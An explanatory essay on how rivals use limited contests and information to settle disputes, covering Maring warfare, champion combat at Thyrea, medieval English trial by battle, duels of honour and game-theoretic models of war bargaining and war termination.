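People have also used gatherings to judge how many fighters a group can raise. In *Pigs for the Ancestors* (1968), the anthropologist Roy Rappaport described how this worked among the Maring, who live in small groups in the highlands of New Guinea. A Maring group would hold a long festival and invite friendly groups to dance. The men who came were expected to help their hosts in the next war, so the hosts could estimate their support from the number of dancers.

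When a quarrel among the Maring led to fighting, the two sides often began with what they called a "nothing fight". They shot arrows at each other from behind large shields, far enough apart that few men died. Each side could see how many men the other had brought, and people with ties to both sides had time to call for peace. If that failed, the men fought at close range with axes and spears. Rivals in the sequential assessment game follow a similar order, trying a low-risk test before a dangerous one.

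The number of allies was a reasonable guide to how a full battle would go, because a side whose allies went home could be overrun. But no one had authority over both groups. A weak side could make peace or flee, and if its enemies charged, they might kill anyone they caught and burn its houses.

Rappaport relied on what people told him about these wars, because the Australian administration had ended them before he arrived in 1962. Anthropologists have also disputed his wider argument that Maring rituals kept people, pigs and land in balance. Men might also attend the dances for trade or courtship, so attendance is weaker evidence of military support than a count of the men who turned up to fight.

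### Three hundred against three hundred

Some groups have agreed to let a few fighters take the place of their whole armies. *Trial by Battle* (Leeson, 2011) describes combat between representatives of enemy groups as a diplomatic way to reduce the losses of war. In the most famous Roman example, which is a legend, three brothers from Rome, the Horatii, fight three from Alba Longa, the Curiatii, to decide which city will rule the other.

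The Greek example may be more historical. In the sixth century BC, Sparta and Argos both claimed Thyrea, a district on their border. According to an account written about a century later, they agreed that 300 men from each side would fight and the winning side would get the land. The rest of both armies went home so that neither could help its champions if they were losing. By nightfall only two Argives and one Spartan were alive. The Argives ran home to announce their victory, while the Spartan stayed and stripped the enemy dead.

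The next day both cities claimed to have won, Argos because more of its men had survived and Sparta because its only survivor had stayed on the battlefield. They argued, then fought with their full armies. Many men died on both sides before Sparta won.

The two cities had agreed on how many men would fight, but apparently not on what counted as winning. Sending the armies away prevented interference but left no witnesses and no force to hold the loser to the bargain. If one city had the larger army, fighting with equal numbers removed that advantage, so the result was a poor guide to who would win a war. That city would have had a strong reason to fight on if it lost the contest.

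More than a century later, Argos wanted to try again. In *History of the Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides describes how Argive envoys first asked for arbitration over the land, which Sparta held. When the Spartans refused, the envoys proposed a fifty-year truce during which either city could challenge the other to decide the matter by battle, as before. The Spartans at first considered this "mere folly", but they eventually agreed to the clause.

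The new terms were more careful in some respects. Neither city could issue a challenge while either was at war or suffering from plague, so an opponent could not exploit a temporary weakness. The winners could not pursue the losers across the border, which limited the damage from a defeat. But Thucydides mentions no judge and no new definition of victory. Argos soon allied itself with Athens instead.

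Such stories cannot establish how often champion combat worked, because later writers were more likely to record a fight that left three survivors out of 600 than one that quietly settled a border. The account of Thyrea also explains why Spartans wore their hair long and Argives cut theirs short, so parts of it look like an origin story for these customs. The later negotiations are better evidence because they suggest that both cities at least believed the earlier contest had taken place.

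### Battles in front of a judge

In trial by battle, a court oversaw the same kind of combat. *Trial by Battle in France and England* (Elema, 2015) describes how Plouvier accused a tailor named Coquel of an unlawful killing. Coquel admitted the killing but said it was self-defence. The town normally gave sanctuary to people whose killings had been ruled self-defence or settled with the victim's family. A town official told Plouvier to withdraw the accusation or "prove it by his body". Plouvier chose to fight, and Coquel accepted.

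In England, courts also used combat to decide who owned land. It was their main method for these disputes from the Norman Conquest until 1179. Someone who claimed land got an order that brought the current holder to court. If the judges couldn't establish who was right, each side offered to prove its case through a champion. In theory the claimant's champion was a witness, but in practice both sides hired professionals.

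The champions fought with clubs and small shields. Leeson says the clubs were far less lethal than swords, and counts the shields as protection. British History Online describes a nastier weapon, like a hammer with a horn-tipped point at each end, and cites a legal writer of about 1290 who said the men fought bareheaded and without armour. Still, the historian M. J. Russell found only one champion who died in a land case. A losing champion could end the fight by crying "craven", but he then paid a fine and could never again testify for anyone.

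A champion won if he killed his opponent or made him surrender. If neither happened before the stars came out, the holder kept the land. Every fight therefore had a winner, and a similar rule might have prevented the Spartans and Argives from arguing over who had won at Thyrea. Officials and spectators watched, and the judges forbade anyone to interfere. Afterwards the sheriff received a royal order to put the winning party in possession of the land.

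A fight between two hired men is almost no evidence of which family could win a private war over the land. Under a strong king it could still settle the dispute, because a loser who brought armed followers to take the land back would be defying the court and the king as well as his rival. He could therefore expect to do much worse than in a war between the two families alone, and he had reason to accept the result even if he could have beaten the other family.

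### A rebel baron gives up a manor

Voth and Cassidy's *Rose of Dover, Richard of Chilham and the duel for a manor* reconstructs a case in which a powerful man accepted limited combat. Rose of Dover and her husband Richard, an illegitimate son of King John, claimed the manor of Lesnes in Kent as her inheritance. Their opponents included Robert fitz Walter, who had led the barons' rebellion against John in 1215.

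The case lasted from 1219 to 1227. Fitz Walter and a relative, Richard de Montfichet, then offered champions. Rose and Richard objected that the parties were too closely related for combat, but the court disagreed, and they named two champions. Voth and Cassidy conclude that a duel took place and that Rose's side won. In November 1227 fitz Walter acknowledged her right to 144 acres and gave up his and his heirs' claim to them. Fifteen years later one of the Montfichets held some land at Lesnes from Rose and Richard, which suggests that his family had accepted them as its lords there.

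By this time a landholder could choose a jury, but fitz Walter's side preferred to fight. Voth and Cassidy suggest that a holder might do so if he expected his neighbours to decide against him. Battle was also slow and expensive, and Richard was always in debt, so his opponents may have hoped that he would run out of money. He was able to continue because King Henry III, his half-brother, lent him £40. That was roughly one year's rent for the manor, which Rose and Richard leased out in 1240 for sixteen years for 1,000 marks (about £667, or £42 a year).

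### Was trial by battle an auction?

Leeson argues that trial by battle served a purpose in Norman England's land disputes. When judges could not find the true owner, he says, the next best thing was to give the land to whoever valued it more. Land was hard to resell because the seller often needed the consent of his lord and his heirs, so land awarded to the person who valued it less tended to stay with him. Other writers have usually treated trial by battle as superstitious or wasteful. The economist Gordon Tullock used it to mock modern lawsuits, and Todd Zywicki agreed that it was pure waste.

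Litigants could easily hire champions to fight for them, and better champions charged more. Henry of Fernberg received £20 for one dispute, while John of Smerill agreed to fight for £8 if he won and nothing if he failed to land a blow. Litigants could also hire extra champions so that the other side would have to use a worse one. The Abbot of Meaux did this in a dispute over fishing rights, hiring seven champions although only one could fight.

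Leeson treats these payments as bids in an auction where both sides pay and the higher bidder is more likely to win. If one side spends d and the other spends t, the first wins with probability d/(d + t). Suppose the land is worth v to one litigant and w to the other. The first then does best to spend

v²w/(v + w)²

and has a v/(v + w) chance of winning. If the land is worth £30 to one and £20 to the other, they spend £7.20 and £4.80, and the first wins 60% of the time.

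In an ordinary auction, the litigant who valued the land at £30 would always win, but would have to pay just over £20 to outbid the other. Leeson objects that whoever received this money, whether the king, the judges or the losing side, would have an incentive to encourage false claims. Battle creates the same incentive for champions, but they receive only £12 in total. He counts the payments as the cost of this temptation, and adds the average loss when the land goes to the person who values it less:

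| Value to each side | Total spent on champions | Average loss from the wrong winner | Cost of battle | Cost of an ordinary auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30 and £20 | £12 | £4 | £16 | £20 |
| £60 and £20 | £15 | £10 | £25 | £20 |

In Leeson's model, battle is the better method only if the land is worth at least half as much to one side as to the other. The comparison also assumes that every pound received causes a pound's worth of damage through false claims, but he does not measure that damage. He notes that few people kept a champion permanently on hire, as they might have if false claims had been a constant threat. But he concedes that many may not have been able to afford to, or may have been able to find a champion easily when they needed one.

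A bigger problem is that a rich litigant can outspend a poorer one who values the land more. Leeson replies that the law seems to have barred battle between people of very different status, and that a poorer litigant could in principle borrow. Richard of Chilham did borrow, but from the king, his half-brother. His victory therefore reflects his connections at least as much as the value he placed on Lesnes.

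Leeson also argues that trial by battle declined because land became easier to sell. The timing fits, since the need for consent to a sale faded between about 1175 and 1200, and in 1179 landholders gained the right to choose a jury, which most of them did. But they may have preferred a jury because it was cheaper, safer or more likely to reach the right answer, and those reasons would have applied however easy land was to sell.

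In History News Network's *Just one long ordeal?*, a medievalist dismissed Leeson's related theory of ordeals as resting on false assumptions. In an ordeal, the accused underwent a painful or dangerous test alone, and Leeson's theory depends on people believing that God would protect the innocent. The criticism doesn't automatically apply to his account of trial by battle, which requires only that litigants want to win and that better fighters charge more.

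### Most litigants settled

Once both champions were known, the litigants had some idea of who would win and could save the expense of a fight by settling. Russell found 598 English cases between 1200 and 1250 that mention trial by battle. The parties formally committed to battle in 226 of them, and champions fought in 123. Leeson concludes that nearly 80% of the 598 cases settled, though he acknowledges that some fights may not have taken place because someone died or failed to appear, and that some records may be lost.

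However, of the 226 cases that reached a formal commitment, 54% ended in a fight. About two thirds of those fights, though, were in criminal cases, where the incentives were different. Some of the fighters were accused criminals who fought as an alternative to hanging and had little to gain from a compromise. Only 38 of the fights were in civil cases, and the published totals don't include the number of civil cases. All the figures date from after 1179, so they leave out most of the landholders who preferred a jury.

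Litigants, unlike stags, could agree to divide what they were fighting over. Juliana de Shobnall claimed land from Godfrey de Shobnall, and the two settled after their champions had entered the arena. She received one acre at once, and he paid her twenty shillings and kept the rest for his lifetime, after which it would pass to her and her heirs. After such a settlement, the judges might still order the champions to strike a blow or two so as not to disappoint the crowd.

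In another case, a prior claimed land from a knight named Edward. Their champions exchanged many blows, then both sat down, and neither dared to attack again. The prior and Edward then agreed that Edward would keep the land and pay the prior 19 shillings a year. The prior didn't know that Edward's champion had gone blind during the fight. If he had, he could have demanded far more or had his own champion resume the fight.

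### Fighting to show that one belongs

A duel of honour resembled a judicial duel but had a different purpose. Leeson describes such duels as private and often illegal fights over insults. The economists Douglas Allen and Clyde Reed proposed in *The Duel of Honor* (2006) that duels screened for men who had invested so much in their reputations that they would not risk them by cheating. Gentlemen could not easily see this in each other, but it was useful to know where people gave out offices and favours on trust. Accepting a challenge was a way to show it.

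Suppose everything a man has to live for is worth 100, he would lose his standing by refusing a duel, and each duellist has a 5% chance of being killed. Accepting leaves him with 95 on average. If his standing is worth 40, refusing leaves him with 60, so he should fight. An impostor whose standing is worth only 3 keeps 97 by refusing, so he should refuse. As with a handicap signal, the test works because one man loses more by refusing than the other does. But if half of all duellists died, both men would refuse, and the duel would no longer distinguish them.

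For the same reason, skill should not matter much. If it decided the result, a good shot with no standing could safely accept a challenge, while an honourable man with poor eyesight might refuse. Allen and Reed argue that duelling customs did make the outcome depend largely on luck. Unlike the other contests described here, the duel was never meant to predict who would win a larger fight.

Once two men in a duel had exchanged shots, their companions could declare the quarrel over, even if both had missed. The loser usually had nothing to hand over. Other gentlemen enforced the custom by shunning a man who refused to fight, even where the law forbade him to accept. It is hard to check how dangerous duels were, because a death was more likely to reach a court or a newspaper than a pair of missed shots, so the surviving cases probably exaggerate the risk.

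## Why do states fight when both could agree on the likely winner?

English litigants could often settle once they knew the champions, because both sides could guess the result and avoid paying for a fight. States have even more reason to settle, since a war costs far more than a champion. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey gave a simple explanation of why they sometimes don't: "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." Neither side will give way if both expect to win.

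Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that an explanation of war between sensible leaders is incomplete unless it identifies what kept them from reaching a settlement beforehand. War kills people and destroys property, so two states that fight over a province and end up dividing it would both have done better to agree on the same division without fighting.

### Deals that beat war for both sides

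Suppose that states A and B dispute a territory worth 1. Both think A would have a 60% chance of winning a war, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any peaceful division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both.

These divisions make up the *bargaining range*. In general, if A wins with probability p and war would do damage a to A and b to B, measured as shares of the prize's value, the range runs from p − a to p + b, so its width is a + b. If the territory were worth ten times as much and the war did the same damage, each side's damage would be only 0.01 of the prize, and the range would shrink but still run from 0.59 to 0.61.

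Two evenly matched animals may fight over a valuable prize even when they agree on the odds, because they usually can't divide it. States can usually split what they are disputing, or one can pay the other for it. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Fearon also assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling. A leader who preferred an even chance of winning everything to a guaranteed half might refuse every deal. Fearon doubts there have been many such leaders, though Hitler may have been one.

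Now suppose A believes its chance of winning is 80% and B believes its own is 60%. A won't accept less than 0.7, and B won't let A have more than 0.5, so no deal satisfies both. If both estimates were right, they would add up to 1. They add up to 1.4, and the excess of 0.4 is larger than the combined costs of 0.2. A smaller disagreement need not prevent a deal. If A puts its chance at 65% and B puts its own at 45%, the excess is only 0.1, and both prefer any split that gives A between 0.55 and 0.65 to fighting.

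### Why don't the two sides compare notes?

Blainey blamed such disagreements on irrational moods. Military analysts may also draw different conclusions from the same complicated facts. Fearon concluded that leaders free of these failings could disagree only if one side had *private information*, meaning that it knew something about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other didn't. A state may know better than its rival how well its troops fight or what its allies will do. But then both sides should realize that their estimates are unreliable, and both could gain by sharing what they know.

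Each side also wants a good deal, which gives it a reason to exaggerate its strength. If A demanded less whenever B claimed to be strong, B would make the claim whether or not it was true, and A would learn nothing from it, just as stags would learn nothing from a deep roar that any stag could produce. A state can make its claim more believable by doing something a weaker or less determined state would avoid, such as mobilizing troops or making a public threat that would hurt its leader politically if it proved empty. Such steps can also make war more likely, because backing down becomes harder.

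In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military action against Serbia by Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect on what German leaders believed. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had written to his ambassador in London that there was sure to be "some blustering" in St Petersburg.

Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. If "almost certainly" meant 90%, the two estimates added up to 1.4, as in the example above. Japan had good intelligence about the Russian forces and knew its own largely untested army much better than Russia did. According to Fearon, almost all historians who have studied the case closely think Japan would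 have compromised if Russia had. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan.

Fearon also showed that war can break out when the two sides agree completely about relative strength. Suppose both know that A would win 60% of the time, but A doesn't know how much B would suffer in a war. There is a 60% chance that B's costs are 0.3 and a 40% chance that they are 0.1. A makes one demand, which B can accept or answer with war:

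| A demands | B with costs of 0.3 | B with costs of 0.1 | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | accepts | accepts | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | accepts | fights | 0.74 |

A does better on average by demanding 0.9, even though this carries a 40% risk of war. B could say that its costs were low, but it would say so even if they were high.

In this example, the same demand leads to peace more often than to war, so we can't tell from private information alone which disputes will end in fighting. *War Is in the Error Term* makes this objection to Fearon's account, arguing that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

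### Why a strong state might hide its strength

A strong state may have reason to hide its strength, unlike bluffing crabs and mantis shrimps, which try to seem stronger than they are. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) models a state, either strong or weak, that makes a demand, which its rival either accepts or answers with war. A rival that chooses war can first pay for extra arms, which is worthwhile only against a strong opponent. A strong state that demands a lot reveals its strength and may get a good deal, but if the rival refuses, the state has to fight a better-prepared enemy. A strong state therefore sometimes makes the same modest demand as a weak one. It does this less often when it has more to gain from catching the rival unprepared, because the rival then arms as a precaution.

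Slantchev's main example is China's entry into the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, American-led United Nations forces were advancing through North Korea towards the Chinese border. The American government saw few signs of Chinese military preparation and did not take China's warnings seriously. Meanwhile, China moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. They marched over mountain roads and hid during the day, and officers could shoot anyone who moved when an aircraft appeared. In late November the American command estimated the Chinese force at about 70,000 soldiers at most, against more than 440,000 UN troops. It launched a new offensive, but a mass Chinese counterattack defeated it.

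If China had shown its army, the Americans might have stopped, but they might also have bombed it before it could fight. Slantchev's explanation assumes that China would have preferred to stop them without a war. Some historians think China's leaders wanted to fight, though Slantchev disagrees. If those historians are right, China lost nothing by hiding its army, and the advantage of surprise is enough to explain why it did.

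Secrecy matters even more when a rival could defeat a weapon by learning about it. A state can't impress rivals with a capability it keeps secret, but once it reveals the capability, they may find a countermeasure. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* studies this trade-off in peacetime. It argues that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it, and if they doubt that the rival could respond effectively.

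Their historical case is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War, which Holmes (2020) summarizes in *Article Review 145*. Early Soviet missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to come fairly close to American shores. As the missiles improved and Western navies got better at hunting submarines, the Soviet navy kept its submarines nearer home, where its aircraft and ships could protect them. The Soviets had evidently noticed that their submarines were vulnerable, but their response also made the submarines harder to attack. Holmes adds that the Soviets had long preferred a defensive approach, so the threat may not have been the only reason for the change.

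Holmes thinks a state can reveal some of what it knows about its weapons and hide the rest. It could let rivals know that its missiles can hit ships at a certain distance but keep the technical details secret. Rivals would still need a reason to believe the claim, and appearances can mislead them. He cites the strategist Edward Luttwak, who observed that Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, while American ships looked less impressive because they stored better weapons inside the hull.

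### When one side can't promise to keep a deal

Even if both sides know everything about each other, they may fight because one of them can't make a *commitment*, a promise that the other has reason to believe it will keep even when it would gain by breaking it. The king's officers could enforce a settlement over land in medieval England, but states have no authority above them to enforce theirs.

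Suppose states A and B dispute a territory that yields 1 a year for two years. If they go to war in either year, each side loses 0.1 and the winner gets everything the territory yields from then on. A is growing stronger, and both sides know that its chance of winning is 30% this year but will be 80% next year. If B fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3, while A can expect 0.5. Both would prefer to share the territory 70–30 in B's favour in both years, which gives B 1.4 and A 0.6.

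But next year B could expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from a war, so A could demand 0.9 and B would have to accept. Even if A gave up the whole territory this year, B would get only 1.1 in total, so it does better to attack now. As Fearon notes, B attacks because it expects a bad peace, not because it expects A to attack later.

If A's chance were going to rise only to 40%, B could count on 0.5 next year, and A could keep the peace by letting B have slightly more than 0.8 this year. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, concluded that large, rapid shifts in power make such compensation impossible. He found the same mechanism in disputes over things that affect future strength. The Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967, are one example, since a state that gives up high ground is less able to resist the next demand.

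Powell also found the same problem where attacking first brings a large advantage. In the one-year example, suppose A wins 75% of the time if it attacks first but only 45% if B does. A then needs a share of at least 0.65 to be content with peace, but B will attack if A gets more than 0.55. No division removes both sides' temptation to attack, even though peace would be better for both than a war in which neither struck first. Fearon doubts that this alone has started many wars. The European powers, for example, had been living in peace with the same weapons before war broke out in 1914. He thinks the advantage of striking first is more likely to narrow the bargaining range and so make other problems worse.

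Powell treats indivisible prizes as a commitment problem rather than a separate cause of war, since a deal that both sides prefer exists but the loser can't be trusted to honour it. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Rivals for such a prize could draw lots, as Mafia bosses reportedly did to distribute construction contracts. If A had a 60% chance in the draw, A could expect 0.6 and B 0.4, which is better than war for both. As with animals, though, the loser would have reason to fight anyway. If B lost the draw, it would get nothing by accepting the result, while a war would still be worth 0.3 to it.

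He also argues that uncertainty alone doesn't explain the 1930s well. In the usual models of bargaining under uncertainty, learning what the other side wants should lead to a deal. Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted and made larger and larger concessions. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, British leaders became more confident that they knew his aims, and readier to fight. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

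### Does better private information make peace more likely?

States may also be unsure how much they themselves value winning. In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, Sorokin and Winter (September 2026) ask what happens when states find out. In their model, two rivals escalate until one concedes or a disaster strikes at a point neither can foresee. A disaster leaves both with a payoff of 0. Otherwise, the one that concedes gets 1, and the other gets 1 plus the value it places on winning. Each has a private estimate of that value and chooses how far to escalate before conceding. Like the war-of-attrition models that biologists use for animal contests, the model has no offers or compromises.

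Sorokin and Winter assume that the rivals start out alike, that the value of winning to one is unrelated to its value to the other, and that both care only about their average payoff. The model can have several stable outcomes, so they select one by supposing that each rival has a tiny chance of being a type that never concedes. Their main theorem is that if both rivals' estimates become more accurate, while staying the same on average, the chance that one concedes before a disaster rises. They also prove that both rivals then do better on average.

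With more accurate estimates, a rival that learns it has little to gain concedes earlier, while one that learns it has a lot to gain holds out longer. The first effect wins because one concession is enough to end the confrontation. If winning is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 2, for example, rivals who know nothing more both act on the average, 1. Once each knows its own value exactly, the lower of the two values averages only two thirds. The proof also has to allow for both rivals changing their strategies in response. For values spread evenly over three ranges, Sorokin and Winter calculate these chances of peace:

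| What winning is worth | Neither knows its own value | Both know their own value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 80% | 87% |
| 0 to 2 | 67% | 79% |
| 0 to 10 | 29% | 53% |

Peace is less likely in the lower rows because rivals with more to gain hold out longer. The effect of better information also depends on who gets it. If the rivals start with equally good information, a small improvement for only one of them makes peace more likely, but by about half as much as the same improvement for both. If one rival's information is already better than the other's, even a small improvement for one of them can make a disaster more likely.

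The theorem concerns what winning is worth, so it doesn't test Blainey's claim about who would win. The rivals in it also tell each other nothing and make no offers. The lack of offers matters, as the earlier example of A's demand shows. Suppose B didn't know whether a war would cost it 0.3 or 0.1. It would go by its expected cost, 0.22, and A could safely demand just under 0.82. Once B privately learns its own costs, A does better to demand 0.9 and accept a 40% risk of war. So when one side makes a demand and has to guess what the other will accept, war can become more likely if the other side knows its own costs better.

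## What does fighting reveal that talks cannot?

Most wars end in a negotiated settlement before either side collapses, as Slantchev (2003) notes in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*. The models described so far leave this out, because they treat war as a single event in which the two sides fight until one wins. One possible explanation for why rivals can agree on terms after months of fighting, but not before the war, is that they have learned something about each other in the meantime. Several models therefore let rivals bargain while they fight, and learn from both the battles and the bargaining.

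### What a battle shows

Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1, and A thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong B beats A in 60% of battles, while a weak B does so in 30%. If B wins the first battle, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that B is strong:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 / 0.45, or about 67%.

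A second win raises it to 80%. If B had lost the first battle, it would have fallen to 36%.

Suppose the early battles decide nothing by themselves. If talks fail, the winner of a final battle takes the whole territory, and each side loses 0.04 of the territory's value by fighting it. A will concede at most its estimate of B's chance of winning that battle, plus the 0.04 it saves by not fighting. A strong B knows its chance is 60%, so it won't accept less than 0.56.

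| Battles B has won in a row | Chance that B is strong | B's chance in the final battle, as A sees it | Most that A will concede | Least that a strong B will accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 67% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 80% | 54% | 0.58 | 0.56 |

Before the fighting, no division was acceptable to both A and a strong B. After B has won two battles in a row, they can agree to give B a share of 0.57. B could have told A at the start that it was strong, but a weak B would have said the same. Two straight wins are harder to imitate, since a strong B has a 36% chance of them and a weak B only 9%.

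Slantchev's "principle of convergence" is that fighting stops providing useful information once both sides roughly agree on how likely each outcome is. Neither side has to expect defeat before settling. Side A, for example, still gives itself a 46% chance of winning when it settles. By the same reasoning, a state need not expect victory to start a war. A weak state that a stronger opponent slightly overrates can gain by fighting briefly and then settling.

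Battles also change the military position. In Slantchev's model, the two sides fight each battle over a military objective, and a side wins the war outright by taking all the objectives. Winning a battle improves the winner's terms because the loser has lost ground and also thinks less of its own chances. This may be why armies often try to gain ground just before an armistice.

Other models give these effects different weight. Filson and Werner (2007), in *The Dynamics of Bargaining and War*, discuss extensions of their 2002 model, in which battles use up limited resources and so can shift the military advantage. Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, treat war as a random walk, in which each battle moves one side a step closer to victory. They found that disputes are less likely to turn violent after a long war than after a short one. That would make sense if both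 sides learned more from a long war. Similarly, animals take longer to settle into dominance when they are evenly matched.

### What a refused offer shows

A state can also learn from the offers its opponent rejects. *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (Powell, 2004) models war as a costly process in which either state may collapse and one may be unsure of the other's strength or of what fighting costs it. In an earlier version that Slantchev describes, the uninformed state makes all the offers and improves them step by step. This is called *screening*, because weaker opponents accept early offers and only stronger ones hold out for later ones.

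In the earlier example, A did not know state B's costs. There was a 60% chance that they were high and B would settle for 0.1, and a 40% chance that they were low and B wanted 0.3. A's best single offer was 0.1, which risked a full war but gave A 0.74 on average.

Now suppose the two sides can stop after any battle. A battle costs A 0.05, and it costs B 0.15 if B's costs are high and 0.05 if they are low. For simplicity, it leaves the prospects of further fighting unchanged. A first offers 0.16 and, if B refuses, fights one battle and offers 0.3:

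| | Accepts 0.16 now | Fights a battle, then accepts 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| B with high costs | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| B with low costs | 0.16 | 0.25 |

B accepts the first offer only if its costs are high, so A learns from a refusal that B's costs are low, whoever wins the battle. A now averages 0.76, compared with 0.70 if it offered 0.3 straight away. A B with high costs does better than it would if A knew its costs, because A would then offer only 0.1. A B with low costs does worse, since it has to fight a battle to show that its costs are low. Slantchev found the same pattern in his model, where uncertainty benefits weak states and hurts strong ones.

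Screening depends on delay hurting some opponents more than others. It can work when a state is unsure how strong its opponent is, because a battle is more dangerous for a weak state. But a state may instead be unsure how much its opponent wants to conquer. *Slow to Learn* gives the example of the Taliban in September 2001, who knew that the United States wanted to capture Osama bin Laden but not whether it wanted to overthrow them. If opponents with small and large aims lose equally from another month of fighting, refusing to settle doesn't reveal which kind an opponent is. The article concludes that such wars last longer without benefiting either side.

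Slantchev argued that bargaining reveals more than battles, because a state chooses which offers to refuse, while luck and confusion affect how battles turn out. He thought this might explain why governments often put off talks until after an armistice. However, part of his original argument turned out to be wrong. He had argued that an opponent would reveal its strength within two battles, a weak one by accepting the first offer, a moderately strong one by making a reasonable counteroffer, and a strong one by making an unreasonable one.

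In a correction published under the same title, Slantchev (2006) showed that the proof fails. A moderately strong state that is patient enough may prefer to copy the strong state's unreasonable counteroffer and wait for its opponent to improve the terms. The opponent then cannot tell the two types of state apart by their counteroffers, although it can still learn which one it faces from the response to its next offer.

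### Do wars end as these models predict?

Weisiger (2016), in *Learning from the Battlefield*, notes that theorists disagree about how, and to what extent, battlefield information promotes settlement. The disagreement is hard to resolve partly because most tests used whole wars or years of war as their data, so they could not relate a war's end to particular battles.

In *Settling It on the Field*, Ramsay (2008) used a US Army database to examine 379 battles from fifteen twentieth-century wars. He divided wars between several countries into pairs of opponents, for a total of 35 pairs, and checked whether each battle was the pair's last. To measure how much the two sides could have learned, he counted the days they had spent in battle. He then estimated from the data how the chance of a war ending changed with the number of battle days, without assuming that it rose or fell steadily.

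This matters because he expected the two kinds of learning to produce different patterns in when wars end. If battles gradually correct mistaken beliefs about who would win, a war should become more likely to end as battle days accumulate. If fighting instead screens out states that were bluffing about their willingness to fight, many wars should end early, and the chance of an ending should then fall because both sides in the remaining wars are determined.

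A war's chance of ending rose over the first 30 to 40 battle days, then fell for a long time. After 250 to 300 battle days, a war was less likely to end than at its first battle. The chance rose steeply at the longest durations, which Ramsay attributes to exhaustion. He concludes that the results favour screening over the gradual correction of beliefs.

The long decline has another possible explanation. If some wars are fought over a minor border and others over a government's survival, the minor wars will tend to end first, leaving those that are harder to settle, even if no one learns anything from the fighting. Ramsay partly addressed this by allowing for lasting differences between wars and between decades. The curve kept its shape, but the evidence for it weakened (p = 0.11). The database also covers mainly Western powers and Israel, and leaves out naval battles.

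Some of his other results are hard to reconcile with simple learning from battles. If a battle departed sharply from the earlier trend, the two sides should have learned a lot from it, making the war more likely to end. The estimated probability of an ending did rise from about 8% for the smallest departures to 25% for the largest, but this could have been due to chance. Each additional net victory for the state that started the war made an ending about one percentage point less likely. These victories may have shown the defender that it was weaker but also shown the attacker that it could demand more.

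Ramsay found no effect of earlier negotiations or outside mediation, though he calls his measure of diplomacy poor. *Quantifying Two Centuries of War*, a chapter of the book *Words of War*, describes fuller data on fighting and negotiation in more than ninety wars between 1823 and 2003. According to a later chapter, *Talking to Fight*, outside pressure and battlefield trends together explain a great deal about how states negotiate. A state may therefore negotiate because its allies insist, in which case its opponent learns little about whether that state is ready to settle.

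### Why do some wars last for years?

If states learn from refused offers, they should learn quickly. In the screening example, suppose A could make a new offer after every tenth of a battle. A high-cost B would then lose only 0.015 by waiting for the better offer, so it would refuse anything below 0.285. A would save very little by starting with a low offer, and the dispute would end almost at once. Fearon argues in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* that fully rational opponents can update their estimates from each other's bargaining behaviour, which pushes them towards a rapid settlement. Ignorance may explain why a war starts, but it is harder to see how two governments could stay ignorant through years of fighting.

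In *Logics of War*, Weisiger combined a statistical analysis of two centuries of interstate wars with nine case studies. He found that when leaders go to war expecting an easy victory, they usually learn their mistake quickly and with fairly few casualties, but he traces the most destructive wars to mistrust of the opponent's intentions. One of his cases is the Paraguayan War of 1864–1870, which killed a larger share of the population than any other modern war.

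But learning can take a long time if battles are a poor guide to strength. In the first example, a strong B needs about eight battles on average to make A 80% confident that it is strong. If a strong B won 55% of battles and a weak one 45%, the strong B would need about seventy. Few wars have that many battles. Ramsay's 35 pairs fought an average of eleven recorded battles and a maximum of 79.

Fearon and Jin (2021) found in *Armed Conflict Bargaining* that wars can be quite long in a model where one side has private information about its military capability, even though the two sides can exchange offers while they fight. The chance of a settlement in their model first falls, then rises. Ramsay's curve has the same shape, except that it also rises in the first few weeks of battle. A low chance of settlement in the middle of a long war therefore doesn't prove that the opponents have nothing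 left to learn.

Strength can also change while the two sides are trying to measure it. When an army loses experienced soldiers, receives new weapons or gains an ally, its past battles become a poor guide to the next one. Similarly, a young stag that once lost may win after it has grown.

Finally, some wars may continue for reasons that information can't remove. If one side expects the other to grow stronger and then break any agreement, knowing the exact odds of winning won't help them settle. The threat to keep fighting can also prolong a war. Slantchev (2003), in *The Power to Hurt*, modelled two fully informed states that gain nothing from fighting itself. He found that they may still fight, even though some agreements would leave both better off than the settlement they eventually reach. The length of a war is therefore weak evidence of how much the two sides had to learn.

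### How states differ from stags

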